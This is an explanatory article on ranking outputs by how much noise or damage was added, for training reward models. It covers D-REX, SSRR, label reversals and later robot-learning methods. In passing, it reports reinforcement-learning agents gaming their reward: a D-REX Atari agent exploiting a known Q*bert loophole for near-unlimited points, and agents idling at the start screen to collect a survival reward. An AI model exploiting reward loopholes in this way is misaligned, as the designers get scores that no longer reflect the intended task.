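# When Ranking Outputs by How Much They Were Degraded Goes Wrong

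## How outputs are ranked by degrading them, and what that assumes

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on comparisons. A person picks the better of two outputs for the same task, and the system learns from many such choices. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either one. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, with one output marked chosen and the other rejected.

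*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a pair of outputs costs about $1.30 when a person picks the better one, and one to two cents when one language model writes the pair and another labels it. Degradation ranking needs no labeller. An experimenter damages one version of an output more than another and, knowing how much damage each received, marks the less damaged version as better without judging either.

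Ranking outputs this way assumes that more damage makes an output worse. This is often true, but when it isn't, the label is wrong, and training uses it just like a correct one.

### Two small examples

A simulated cart carries an upright pole and can be pushed left or right. A policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) keeps the pole up for a while. To degrade its behaviour, the experimenter adds epsilon-greedy noise, which at each step has probability epsilon of replacing the policy's action with a uniformly random one. With only two actions, half of the random picks match the policy's action, so an epsilon of 0.2 changes about one push in ten. The experimenter runs the cart once at 0.2 and once at 0.6, and marks the 0.2 run as the better one without checking how long the pole stayed up in either. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) rank a robot's behaviour this way in *Better-than-Demonstrator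 Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*.

For text, suppose a question asks when people first landed on the Moon, and the stored answer is "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, with Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin aboard." A script changes 1969 to 1967 in one copy. In a second copy, it makes the same change and also replaces Buzz Aldrin with John Glenn. The three versions have zero, one and two errors. They form three preference pairs, and the version with fewer errors is the chosen one in each. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) draws part of its training data from "controlled degradations of optimal responses", where the responses are a tutor's replies to a pupil's mistake.

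The supply of pairs is almost unlimited. Ten noise levels with ten runs each make 100 runs, and pairing every two runs from different levels gives 4,500 pairs. Runs from the same level aren't paired because nothing ranks them. Editing text takes even less computation. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds 22,000 pairs of captions in ten seconds on a single processor core. In the tutoring project, comparing every poor reply with every acceptable one gave 52,540 pairs, and the researchers discarded most of them at random.

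Two terms help describe when the labels are right. The perturbation level is the amount of noise or the number of errors added, like a dose in pharmacology. It is epsilon in the cart example and the error count in the Moon example. The response curve is average quality as a function of the perturbation level, where quality means whatever the trainer cares about, such as how many seconds the pole stays up.

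Suppose those averages come out as follows.

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds upright | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 34 |

The curve has a flat stretch between levels 0 and 0.1, where quality does not change, and a reversal between 0.6 and 0.9, where more perturbation raises quality. A curve is monotone if it never changes direction, so this one would be monotone if it stopped at 0.6, even with the flat stretch.

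A reversed pair is a preference pair whose label favors the worse output. A "reversal" is a feature of averages, and many reversed pairs occur even on curves that have no reversal.

### From pairs to a score

The usual next step is to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, always positive, and item A wins against item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does in its derivation, turns this into

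P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because the probability depends only on the difference between scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For one pair, the loss to minimise is

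loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen output 2 higher than the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen output 2 lower. Quality affects the loss only through which output is labeled "chosen". The loss also has no way to represent a tie. If the two outputs are equally good, the model can still bring its loss below 0.69 by scoring the chosen one higher, and it will do so using any feature that happens to distinguish them.

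*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, because any order-preserving transformation of the true reward works equally well for the later optimisation. By this argument, the size of the gap between two outputs can be wrong as long as the model correctly identifies which is better. A degradation label supplies only this ordering.

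There is an exact result about what the scores end up measuring. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which chosen outputs come from one source and rejected outputs come, independently, from another. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model then fits the preferences exactly, with the score

r(y) = log (probability of y from the chosen source / probability of y from the rejected source).

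For the cart with two noise levels, this result means that a run three times as likely at epsilon 0.2 as at 0.6 gets a score of log 3, about 1.1, however long the pole stayed up. The score measures how typical a run is of gentle noise, so it can stand in for quality only to the extent that runs more typical of gentle noise are also better. The result doesn't apply directly to the Moon answers, because an edited copy depends on the original it came from.

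*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for language models, DPO, that uses the same pairs and the same loss without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to output y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the two may differ. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and the effect is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the opposite order to their labels.

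### An order of averages is not an order of pairs

"More damage makes a worse output" can mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- Average quality falls as the perturbation level rises.
- A randomly drawn pair usually has the right label, meaning that the less perturbed output is better more than half the time.
- Every pair has the right label.

A plot of the response curve tests only the claim about averages. But the training data contains a label for every pair, and the loss uses each label as separate evidence.

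Many pairs can be reversed even when the averages fall as noise increases. The cart averages 40 seconds at epsilon 0.2 and 30 seconds at epsilon 0.6. If the times at each level follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, about one run in six at the higher noise level lasts longer than the 40-second average at the lower level.

To get the share of correctly ordered pairs, look at the difference between one run from each level. If the runs are independent, that difference is itself normal, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 100 + 100, so its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14.1. The lower-noise run wins whenever the difference is positive, and so

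share of correct pairs = Φ(difference in means / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here that is Φ(10 / 14.1) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76. Roughly 24% of the pairs are reversed, on a stretch of the curve where nothing has gone wrong.

Labels become less accurate when the levels are closer together. If two neighbouring levels differ by 2 seconds on average, the share of correctly labelled pairs drops to 56%, not much better than chance. To get 99% of labels right, the averages would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Adding levels to get more pairs therefore also adds pairs with nearly worthless labels, unless the rule leaves out pairs from neighbouring levels.

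The calculation assumes that the two outputs are independent. That is reasonable for two separate runs of a cart, but not for two edits of one sentence, whose qualities are correlated because both keep the merits of the original. If the qualities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and the same gap of one standard deviation, almost 99% of the pairs are ranked correctly instead of 76%. This is a strong reason to build both outputs in a pair from the same item wherever the task allows it.

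Even when average performance falls as noise increases, most pairs can still be ranked wrongly. Suppose that low-noise runs last 100 seconds 30% of the time and fail immediately otherwise, while high-noise runs always last 10 seconds. The averages are 30 and 10 seconds, which is the expected order, but the low-noise run wins only 30% of the comparisons. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) explains that the two criteria can give different orders because comparing means considers only the size of the differences, while counting wins considers only how often they go each way.

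The win-counting criterion is called stochastic precedence, and *Stochastic precedence and minima among dependent variables* (2019) points out that it need not be transitive. Suppose three noise levels produce qualities of 2, 4 or 9, of 1, 6 or 8, and of 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances within each level. Outputs from the 2-4-9 level beat those from the 1-6-8 level in five of the nine possible comparisons. The 1-6-8 level beats the 3-5-7 level by the same margin, and so does the 3-5-7 level against the 2-4-9 level. No ranking of the three levels agrees with the majority in every match-up. All three levels have an average quality of 5, so the response curve would be flat.

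### Ways the order can fail

Random spread reverses some pairs even when the perturbation does what it should. The other failures come from the perturbation itself.

An edit may be harmless. If the script that edits the Moon answer replaces "Buzz Aldrin" with "Edwin Aldrin", his birth name, the supposedly damaged copy is as accurate as the original. The response curve is flat where this happens. It can also be flat because the damage is already complete. A grader who accepts only fully correct answers will reject an answer with one error, so adding a second makes no difference.

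Harmless perturbations can be very common. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) makes rejected images by using an image model to repaint part of a real one, then drops every pair in which the damage is "visually negligible", based on an automatic score of how much people would like each image. Of 10,475 candidates, 4,041 remain. The pairs therefore depend on an automatic judge as well as on degradation, though the filter seems sensible.

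A related problem arises when answers are labeled as chosen or rejected according to where they came from. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives an example in which the rejected answer, sampled from a language model, is factually correct and differs from the chosen one only in style. Training on this pair would teach a preference about style even though the label is supposed to reflect accuracy, so the method swaps the two labels.

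The perturbation may also improve the output. Suppose the stored answer dated the landing to 1968 and the script, changing one digit at random, wrote 1969, so that the "damaged" copy is the correct one. This can happen only if the original was flawed, so the risk is greatest where the starting outputs are mediocre. If helpful changes outweigh harmful ones over some range of degradation levels, the response curve reverses there, and most labels from that range may be backwards.

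The effect of a degradation may also depend on the item. Deleting the last sentence ruins a proof but improves an answer that ends with a false aside. The average effect across items can then mislead in either direction. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) analyzes the medical version of this problem, in which a treatment helps most patients, yet a random treated patient usually does worse than a random untreated one.

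In a version of their example, two thirds of the items have quality 3 intact and 2 after damage, and the remaining third have quality 1 intact and 4 after damage. Pairs built from a single item are labeled correctly 67% of the time. Pairs that compare an intact output from one item with a damaged output from another are labeled correctly only when both items come from the larger group, which happens in 4 cases out of 9, or 44%. Average quality rises with damage, from 2.33 to 2.67, so the response curve reverses even though damage makes most items worse.

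Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, because each patient either gets it or does not. An experimenter who degrades text has both versions and could check which is better, but checking requires the judgment that degradation ranking is meant to avoid.

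## Ranking a robot's behaviour by the noise added to it

A robot that learns by copying demonstrations seldom outperforms the demonstrator. One method for getting past that limit is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), in which a person ranks several demonstrations from worst to best, a reward model is trained on the ranking, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores higher than any of them. But ranking is tedious, and people struggle to rank demonstrations that are about equally good. Brown and colleagues later developed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which ranks behaviour by how much noise was added to it, so a person doesn't have to.

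A learner can outperform its demonstrator by using a ranking, because the ranking shows which features of the behaviour matter. If forward speed is higher in the clean runs and wobbling is more common in the noisy ones, then speed is probably good and wobbling is probably bad. A feature that is equally common at every noise level probably has nothing to do with the reward. Reinforcement learning can then train the learner to move faster than the demonstrator ever did. This works only if noise makes the behaviour worse, so D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than a purely random policy.

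### The algorithm

1. Clone the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the actions recorded in them. Brown and colleagues used a single demonstration of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game. The demonstrators were reinforcement-learning agents stopped partway through training, so they were mediocre on purpose.
2. Add epsilon-greedy noise to the clone at several levels and record some runs at each. The robots had 20 levels (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95) with five runs per level. The Atari games had five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with 20 runs per level. Both schedules give 100 runs.
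3. Rank the runs by level, with less noise counting as better.
4. Fit a reward. The network scores single states, and the score of a run is the sum over its states. Those sums go into the Bradley–Terry loss.
5. Run reinforcement learning on the fitted reward, for a million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games.

The appendix describes several adjustments that make wrong labels rarer. For the robots, Brown and colleagues discarded every pair whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, and report that this made training more stable. With 20 levels, the rule removes 85 of the 190 combinations of levels, or 45%. The labels are least reliable for these combinations because their noise levels are closest together.

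On the Atari games, they trained on snippets of 50 to 200 frames rather than whole runs. The snippet from the less noisy run had to start no earlier than the other one, so that the dull opening of a good run wouldn't be compared with the late stages of a bad one. They also set the lowest noise level above zero, because a noiseless clone often got stuck.

Part of the ranking doesn't come from noise. For each game, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else, including fully random play. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. The fix is sensible for these games, but it relies on a human judgement about what counts as bad.

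Brown and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that rankings can narrow down the true reward quickly. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, then under some simplifying assumptions each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons rule out 99% of the wrong candidates. The comparisons must be correct, because a mislabelled comparison treated as a hard constraint rules out the true reward.

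### What D-REX achieved

The table gives average scores on the real objective. The last column is a control, in which the agent gets one point for every time step and learns nothing from rankings. Brown and colleagues report this control only for the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
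| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah the gain was 418%, and the ranking gave a useful reward even though the clone was a poor copy of its demonstrator. On Hopper the gain was 77%, but the scores had a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL, an older method that trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to tell from the demonstrations, scored higher on Hopper, at 2,700. Each D-REX figure is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

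The D-REX agent's Q*bert score is less impressive than it looks, because the agent found a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. The control reached 17,074 on the same game without any ranking. It also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider and Breakout, so staying alive was enough to beat the demonstrations on three of the games. Enduro and Seaquest are the best evidence that the agent learned something from the ranking, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and the control scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest.

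In Pong, the clone won by 8.6 points on average, while the agent trained on the learned reward lost by an average of 9.5 and lost its worst game 21 to 0. Brown and colleagues plotted performance against noise for all nine tasks and describe the decline as near-monotonic. The Pong labels were therefore probably right on average, but the agent trained on the reward learned from them still played worse than the clone, which used no learned reward.

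Those plots are decent evidence for the overall downward trend but weak evidence about its details. The Atari curves have five points each, so a bump between 0.02 and 0.25 would not show up. The robot curves have 20 points, but each point averages only five runs.

### When noise does harm

Brown and colleagues explain why the curves fall by counting mistakes. Suppose each state has exactly one optimal action out of |A|, the clone picks it with probability β, and the noise level is ε.

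Where the clone is right, a mistake requires a random draw that lands on some other action, which has probability ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. Where the clone is wrong, the policy makes a mistake unless a random draw happens to hit the optimal action, so the probability is 1 − ε/|A|. Weighting these two by β and 1 − β gives

error rate = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

The slope with respect to ε is −(1 − β) + (|A| − 1)/|A|, which simplifies to

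slope = β − 1/|A|.

A random guess is right 1/|A| of the time, so noise adds mistakes only if the clone is right more often than that. If β is below 1/|A|, every increase in noise reduces mistakes, and ranking by noise level gets the order backwards.

The cart from the earlier example has two actions, so the threshold is one half. Here are the error rates of a good clone and a bad one.

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
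|---|---|---|---|
| Clone right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Clone right 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Brown and colleagues write down the full formula for the error rate, but instead of taking its slope, they assume that |A| is large and replace (|A| − 1)/|A| with 1. The error rate then becomes 1 − β(1 − ε). Its slope is β, which can't be negative, so noise never lowers the error rate. For the cart, the approximation puts the error rate of a fully random policy at 100% when it is really 50%. Even an Atari joystick allows only 18 actions, so the threshold there is small but still at least 5.6%.

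A clone that falls below chance on average should be rare, because D-REX starts from demonstrations that beat random play. The problem is the assumption that β is the same in every state. A clone might choose correctly in 95% of states and always wrongly in the other 5%. Its average β would be far above the threshold, but noise would still help it in that 5%. If those states decide how the run ends, a noisier run may well score higher.

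The argument also treats the states a policy visits as independent of one another and of the noise. If noise doesn't change which states come up, the expected number of mistakes is linear in ε, even when β varies from state to state, so it can't rise over one range of ε and fall over another. A response curve can reverse partway along only because a random action changes which states come later, and the model leaves that out.

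Counting mistakes has other limits. It treats all mistakes as equally harmful, though in Breakout most wrong moves do no harm and a badly timed one loses the ball. It assumes each state has a single optimal action, but many states have several. It also needs a finite list of actions, but the simulated robots choose from a continuous range. A random draw from that range essentially never hits the exact optimum, and the threshold has no clear meaning.

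Under its assumptions, the argument applies to individual pairs of runs as well as to averages. For example, over 200 steps on the cart, the good clone makes an average of 36 mistakes at epsilon 0.2 and 68 at epsilon 0.6. The standard deviations are about 5.4 and 6.7, so the less noisy run makes fewer mistakes in well over 99.9% of pairs. The average gap between two noise levels grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the spread grows only with its square root, which is a good reason to prefer long runs. However, a run with fewer mistakes does not necessarily score higher.

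Brown and colleagues add a second result to account for early mistakes that lead to later ones. If J is read as a cost, as in the earlier work they draw on, the result is that a noisy clone's cost over T steps exceeds the optimal policy's by at most T²(1 − β(1 − ε)). This upper bound rises with noise, but the cost itself may not, so the result doesn't rule out a reversal.

### Fitting a curve instead of an order

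A year later, in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) accepted that noise does harm but objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give it the same information as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%.

Their theorem makes this precise. Take one run from each of three levels, with scores r₁, r₂ and r₃ from least to most noise, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The middle score appears in two of the three comparisons, so the part of the loss that depends on it is

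−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₂ − r₃).

Raising r₂ makes the first term worse and the second better. The two effects balance when r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, which gives

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

The loss therefore pulls the middle run's score to the midpoint, regardless of the run's noise level or performance. In a real network, the runs share states, so their scores can't change independently, and the middle score tends toward the midpoint but may not reach it.

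The tendency is clear in data from dance generation. In *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) applied the D-REX method to a model that generates dances to music and measured their quality at each noise level.

| Epsilon | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human movement (lower is better) | 13.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
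| Alignment with the beat (higher is better) | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.243 |
| Average learned score | 206 | 128 | 52 | −20 | −92 |

By the first measure, 61% of the damage happens between noise levels of 0.02 and 0.25, and further noise adds less and less. The learned score falls in nearly equal steps of 71 to 79 points. A network that only counted random moves would produce similar steps. The reward model picks the less noisy of two dances about 97% of the time, even for music it never trained on, but that figure measures how well it detects noise.

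In the dance table, alignment with the beat improves slightly as the noise rises from 0.25 to 0.50, while the other measures of quality and variety get worse at every step. The improvement is small enough to be chance. If it is real, ranking by noise could label the same pair of dances correctly for naturalness and wrongly for rhythm.

As argued earlier, a reward model needs only the right order to pick the better of two outputs. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between rewards also matters, because the method adds up rewards over states and averages over possible outcomes. A reward that exaggerates the difference between mediocre and terrible runs can favour a cautious policy over one that is better on average.

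*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a counterexample to the ranking loss itself. It constructs a finite dataset for a problem with a single decision. Every reward that maximises the T-REX likelihood on this dataset scores the truly best action below another action by at least a fixed margin. The paper extends the counterexample to D-REX, which uses the same likelihood.

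Chen and colleagues wanted to learn the shape of the curve from data. They trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated robots, injected noise, and found that a sigmoid with four parameters described the response curves well:

quality(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Here η is the noise level, c is the height of the drop, y₀ the vertical offset, x₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. Averaged over tasks and policies, the sigmoid had an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 for the spacing that D-REX implies.

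The 0.996 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the Atari games had only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any five points that fall smoothly. The fit means more for the robots, which had 20 levels.

A bigger concern is that Chen and colleagues trained each policy behind the curves until it stopped improving. Such a policy does better than a random action in almost every state, so adding noise will rarely improve it, and by the mistake-counting argument its curve should fall. But the method is for people who have only poor demonstrations, and a policy learned from those is far more likely to have states where a random action is an improvement.

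A sigmoid also can't fit a curve that changes direction, such as one that rises and then falls, because its slope has the same sign as c × k at every noise level. In principle, it could fit the curve of a clone so bad that more noise always helps.

Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), uses the sigmoid like this. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a rough reward and a policy together from the demonstrations. It adds noise to that policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the sigmoid to those scores. Finally it trains a new reward so that the total for each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level:

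loss = average of (total reward of the run − quality(η))².

Unlike D-REX, this procedure takes into account how good the runs seem. But it fits a sigmoid, which Chen and colleagues describe as a low-pass filter that removes the jitter in the network's output. If the rough reward picked up a real bump in the response curve, the fit would flatten that too.

The rough reward is least reliable on noisy runs because AIRL mostly trains it on runs without noise. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during that training. Chen and colleagues compared D-REX and SSRR on the same sets of runs by measuring how well the learned reward correlated with the true reward.

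| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Cloned policy | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL policy | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL policy | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL policy | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL policy | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The paper's results section agrees with the table, but its introduction gives different figures for D-REX (0.854, 0.797 and 0.621). The first looks like a typo for 0.845. The second is for D-REX with AIRL runs. Brown and colleagues designed D-REX to use cloned runs, and that version scored −0.023 on Hopper.

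The correction changes the conclusions. On Hopper, both methods failed completely with the cloned policy and did well with the other two policies, so the problem lay in the runs, not the loss. With cloned runs, SSRR had hardly any advantage on any of the robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the problem lay in the loss. D-REX got 0.199 and SSRR 0.970 on identical Noisy-AIRL runs, which clearly shows that the order of the noise levels can be too little information.

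D-REX did well on Hopper in 2019 and failed in 2020, possibly in part because of a simulator setting. Hopper can be set to end an episode when the robot falls over, which makes the total reward almost proportional to the episode's length. Any constant positive reward would then correlate nearly perfectly with the true total reward. Chen and colleagues turned this setting off for Hopper and Ant. Brown and colleagues ran a control that gave one point per step, but only on the Atari games, so we can't tell from it how much of their Hopper result came from survival alone.

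Chen and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 (+49%) | 2,853 (+163%) |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 (+39%) | 3,298 (+192%) |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 (+89%) | 3,944 (+241%) |

The paper's introduction again gives different figures, with a gain of 141% for SSRR on Ant and the D-REX gains for Hopper and Ant swapped. The percentages shown here follow from the scores above and match the average gain of 199% that the paper reports elsewhere. For both methods, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which isn't possible in a real application because the true reward is unknown.

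They also tried SSRR on a real robot arm that plays table tennis. Five human-guided strokes served as demonstrations, and they added noise by randomly disturbing the joint speeds an increasing number of times. The trained arm returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did. The abstract also reports 40% more topspin, but downward acceleration, the paper's measure of spin, rose by 14%. The learned reward rose by 40%, so the abstract may give that figure for topspin by mistake.

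### Degraded runs in robot learning since 2025

Both methods have fallen out of use, but noise ranking survives, usually with some check on the outcome. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) taught small boats to play capture the flag, two against two. They kept the D-REX ranking rule but rejected the sigmoid, partly because a curve chosen in advance may bias the result. They train on a pair of runs only if the less noisy run did at least as well on both the score and winning or losing. This check is easy only because the game keeps score. It removes the clearest reversed pairs, but the noise level still decides the ranking when two runs tie.

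Crowley and colleagues also changed what the noise acts on. Their clone chooses among seven behaviours such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and noise replaces that choice with a random one. This clone won 99 of 100 games against a scripted opponent, while a second clone, trained on the low-level steering actions from the same demonstrations, won two. Noise can't make a policy much worse if it already loses almost every game, so the second clone's runs would probably have been about equally bad across a wide range of noise levels.

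Their criticism of D-REX may help explain the Pong result. Because the better snippet must start no earlier than the worse one, the learned reward tends to rise over time and can't easily drop below its starting value. That suits a game in which the player only makes progress, but in a contest such as Pong, a player can end up worse off than at the start. If two very noisy runs both end in defeat, D-REX may rank the final moments of one above the opening of the other, before anyone had scored.

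In simulation, the reward that Crowley and colleagues learned tracked captures by both sides, while the D-REX reward was too noisy to show them clearly. They also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. But the boats ran the cloned policy, so these games don't test a policy trained on the learned reward.

*PROF* (2025) instead uses noisy runs to compare candidate reward functions, based on how reliably each one rates expert demonstrations above ordinary runs and above noisy copies. It adds no noise to the last transition of each run, because a change there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse. This guards directly against reversed labels and is easy to do, but it covers only the final step, so a lucky random action earlier in the run can still turn a failure into a success.

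In a simulator, the program can look up what happened instead of guessing. *SOLE-R1* (2026) injects random deviations into expert runs at points throughout the task. Some of the altered runs end in failure, while others return to a later point on the expert's path, so the same kind of perturbation produces both bad and acceptable runs. *DenseReward* (2026) deliberately creates collisions, failed grasps, dropped objects and jittery motion. It has a separate category for runs in which the robot hits something, recovers and finishes the task. The reward for these runs drops at the collision and then rises again. The method excludes runs that fail its checks from the data.

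For real videos, which lack a simulator's records, researchers now often play the recording backwards. *ReWiND* (2025) gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. If the video plays backwards from the moment of the grasp, the robot seems to have grasped the cup and then dropped it. The reward model learns to lower its score during the reversed part.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses rewinding to make preference pairs. The chosen clip plays forward, and the rejected one plays forward and then backward, or backward throughout. Rewinding is one of three sources of pairs for the model, which trains on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. The other two sources pair successful attempts with failed ones, and recordings of the right task with recordings of the wrong one. Every clip has eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which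 clip was chosen.

Rewinding relies instead on the assumption that an expert always moves towards the goal. This is safer than assuming that every random action does harm, but it can fail in similar ways. If the expert pauses, the rewound clip looks the same as the original. If the expert fumbles and moves away from the goal, playing the fumble backwards shows an improvement.

It is less clear whether such artificial failures teach a reward model to recognise real ones. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot runs. One was a ReWiND model they trained on a large collection of expert demonstrations. On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool use, they agreed on only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, the ReWiND model's reward kept rising as a robot poured nuts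 from a cup and spilled some beside the plate.

Tian and colleagues argue that perturbing a successful run can't reproduce the failures robots get into when they respond to their own mistakes. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate this problem from other possible causes. The other two models learned in different ways and also got worse as the tasks got harder, so artificial failures can't be the whole explanation.

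Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, ran a more direct test on a real robot arm. They adapted the Robometer model with failures from one of four sources: an operator guiding the arm through a mistake, the robot's own attempts, videos of people making mistakes by hand, and scripted perturbations in a simulated copy of the scene, where labels came automatically from the state of the objects. They then used each adapted model as the reward for reinforcement learning on three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

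Training with the unadapted model gave an average success rate of 40%. In the cup-stacking task, it cut success from 45% to 5%, apparently because some cups were already stacked and the model treated the job as half done. The adapted models gave average success rates between 60% and 73%. Guided mistakes gave the highest average and took the most effort to collect.

Scripted perturbations worked well, and on a pouring task they raised success from 35% to 60%. Each average comes from 60 trials, so the differences among the four sources could easily be due to chance. The result is encouraging for artificial failures labelled by outcome, but it doesn't test labelling by the amount of noise.

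Some researchers use differences in skill already present in the data instead of adding noise. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from recordings of several demonstrators of unknown ability. They train a classifier to predict who produced each action, and use it to estimate how much of each demonstrator's behaviour comes from a good policy and how much from a bad one. The recordings are enough to separate the two policies but not to identify the good one, so an expert has to do that, sometimes by answering just one question. D-REX handles the same ambiguity by assuming that the clone is better than random.

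## A stuck policy that random actions set free

A clone can choose good actions almost everywhere and still fail every time because it gets stuck in one place. Random actions may then be its only way out, so adding some noise makes it perform better. The following example is small enough to work out exactly.

### A door and a walkway

A robot stands at a door and has four possible actions: push, pull, step left and step right. The door opens only when pulled, but the clone always pushes. The robot has 50 steps to get through. Behind the door is a narrow walkway that takes 20 steps to cross. At each of those steps, one action is safe and the other three end the episode. The clone always takes the safe action on the walkway.

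Without noise, the robot pushes 50 times and fails. With epsilon-greedy noise, each step at the door is a pull with probability ε/4, so the door opens within 50 steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε/4)^50. On the walkway, each step goes wrong with probability 3ε/4. Putting the two together gives

success = [1 − (1 − ε/4)^50] × (1 − 3ε/4)^20.

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
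| Door opens | 0% | 22% | 47% | 72% | 96% |
| Robot crosses, once through | 100% | 74% | 47% | 21% | 2% |
| Success | 0% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 2% |

The response curve has a reversal between 0 and about 0.047, where success peaks at just under 22%. For small noise levels, the peak lies close to

ε = ln(1 + a/b) / a,

where a is the number of pulls to expect from 50 fully random steps (12.5) and b is the number of missteps to expect from 20 fully random steps (15). This gives 0.048. A more dangerous walkway makes b larger and moves the peak towards zero.

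The mistake-counting argument from the previous section applies to each place separately. At the door, the clone is right 0% of the time and a random action is right one time in four, so noise reduces mistakes. On the walkway, the clone is right 100% of the time, so noise adds mistakes. The curve reverses direction partway because the robot can make mistakes on the walkway only after a random action has got it through the door.

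### The choice of levels decides how many labels are wrong

Ranking runs of this clone by noise level would get five of the ten possible pairs of the table's five levels backwards. Level 0 performs worse than all four other levels, and 0.02 performs worse than 0.05.

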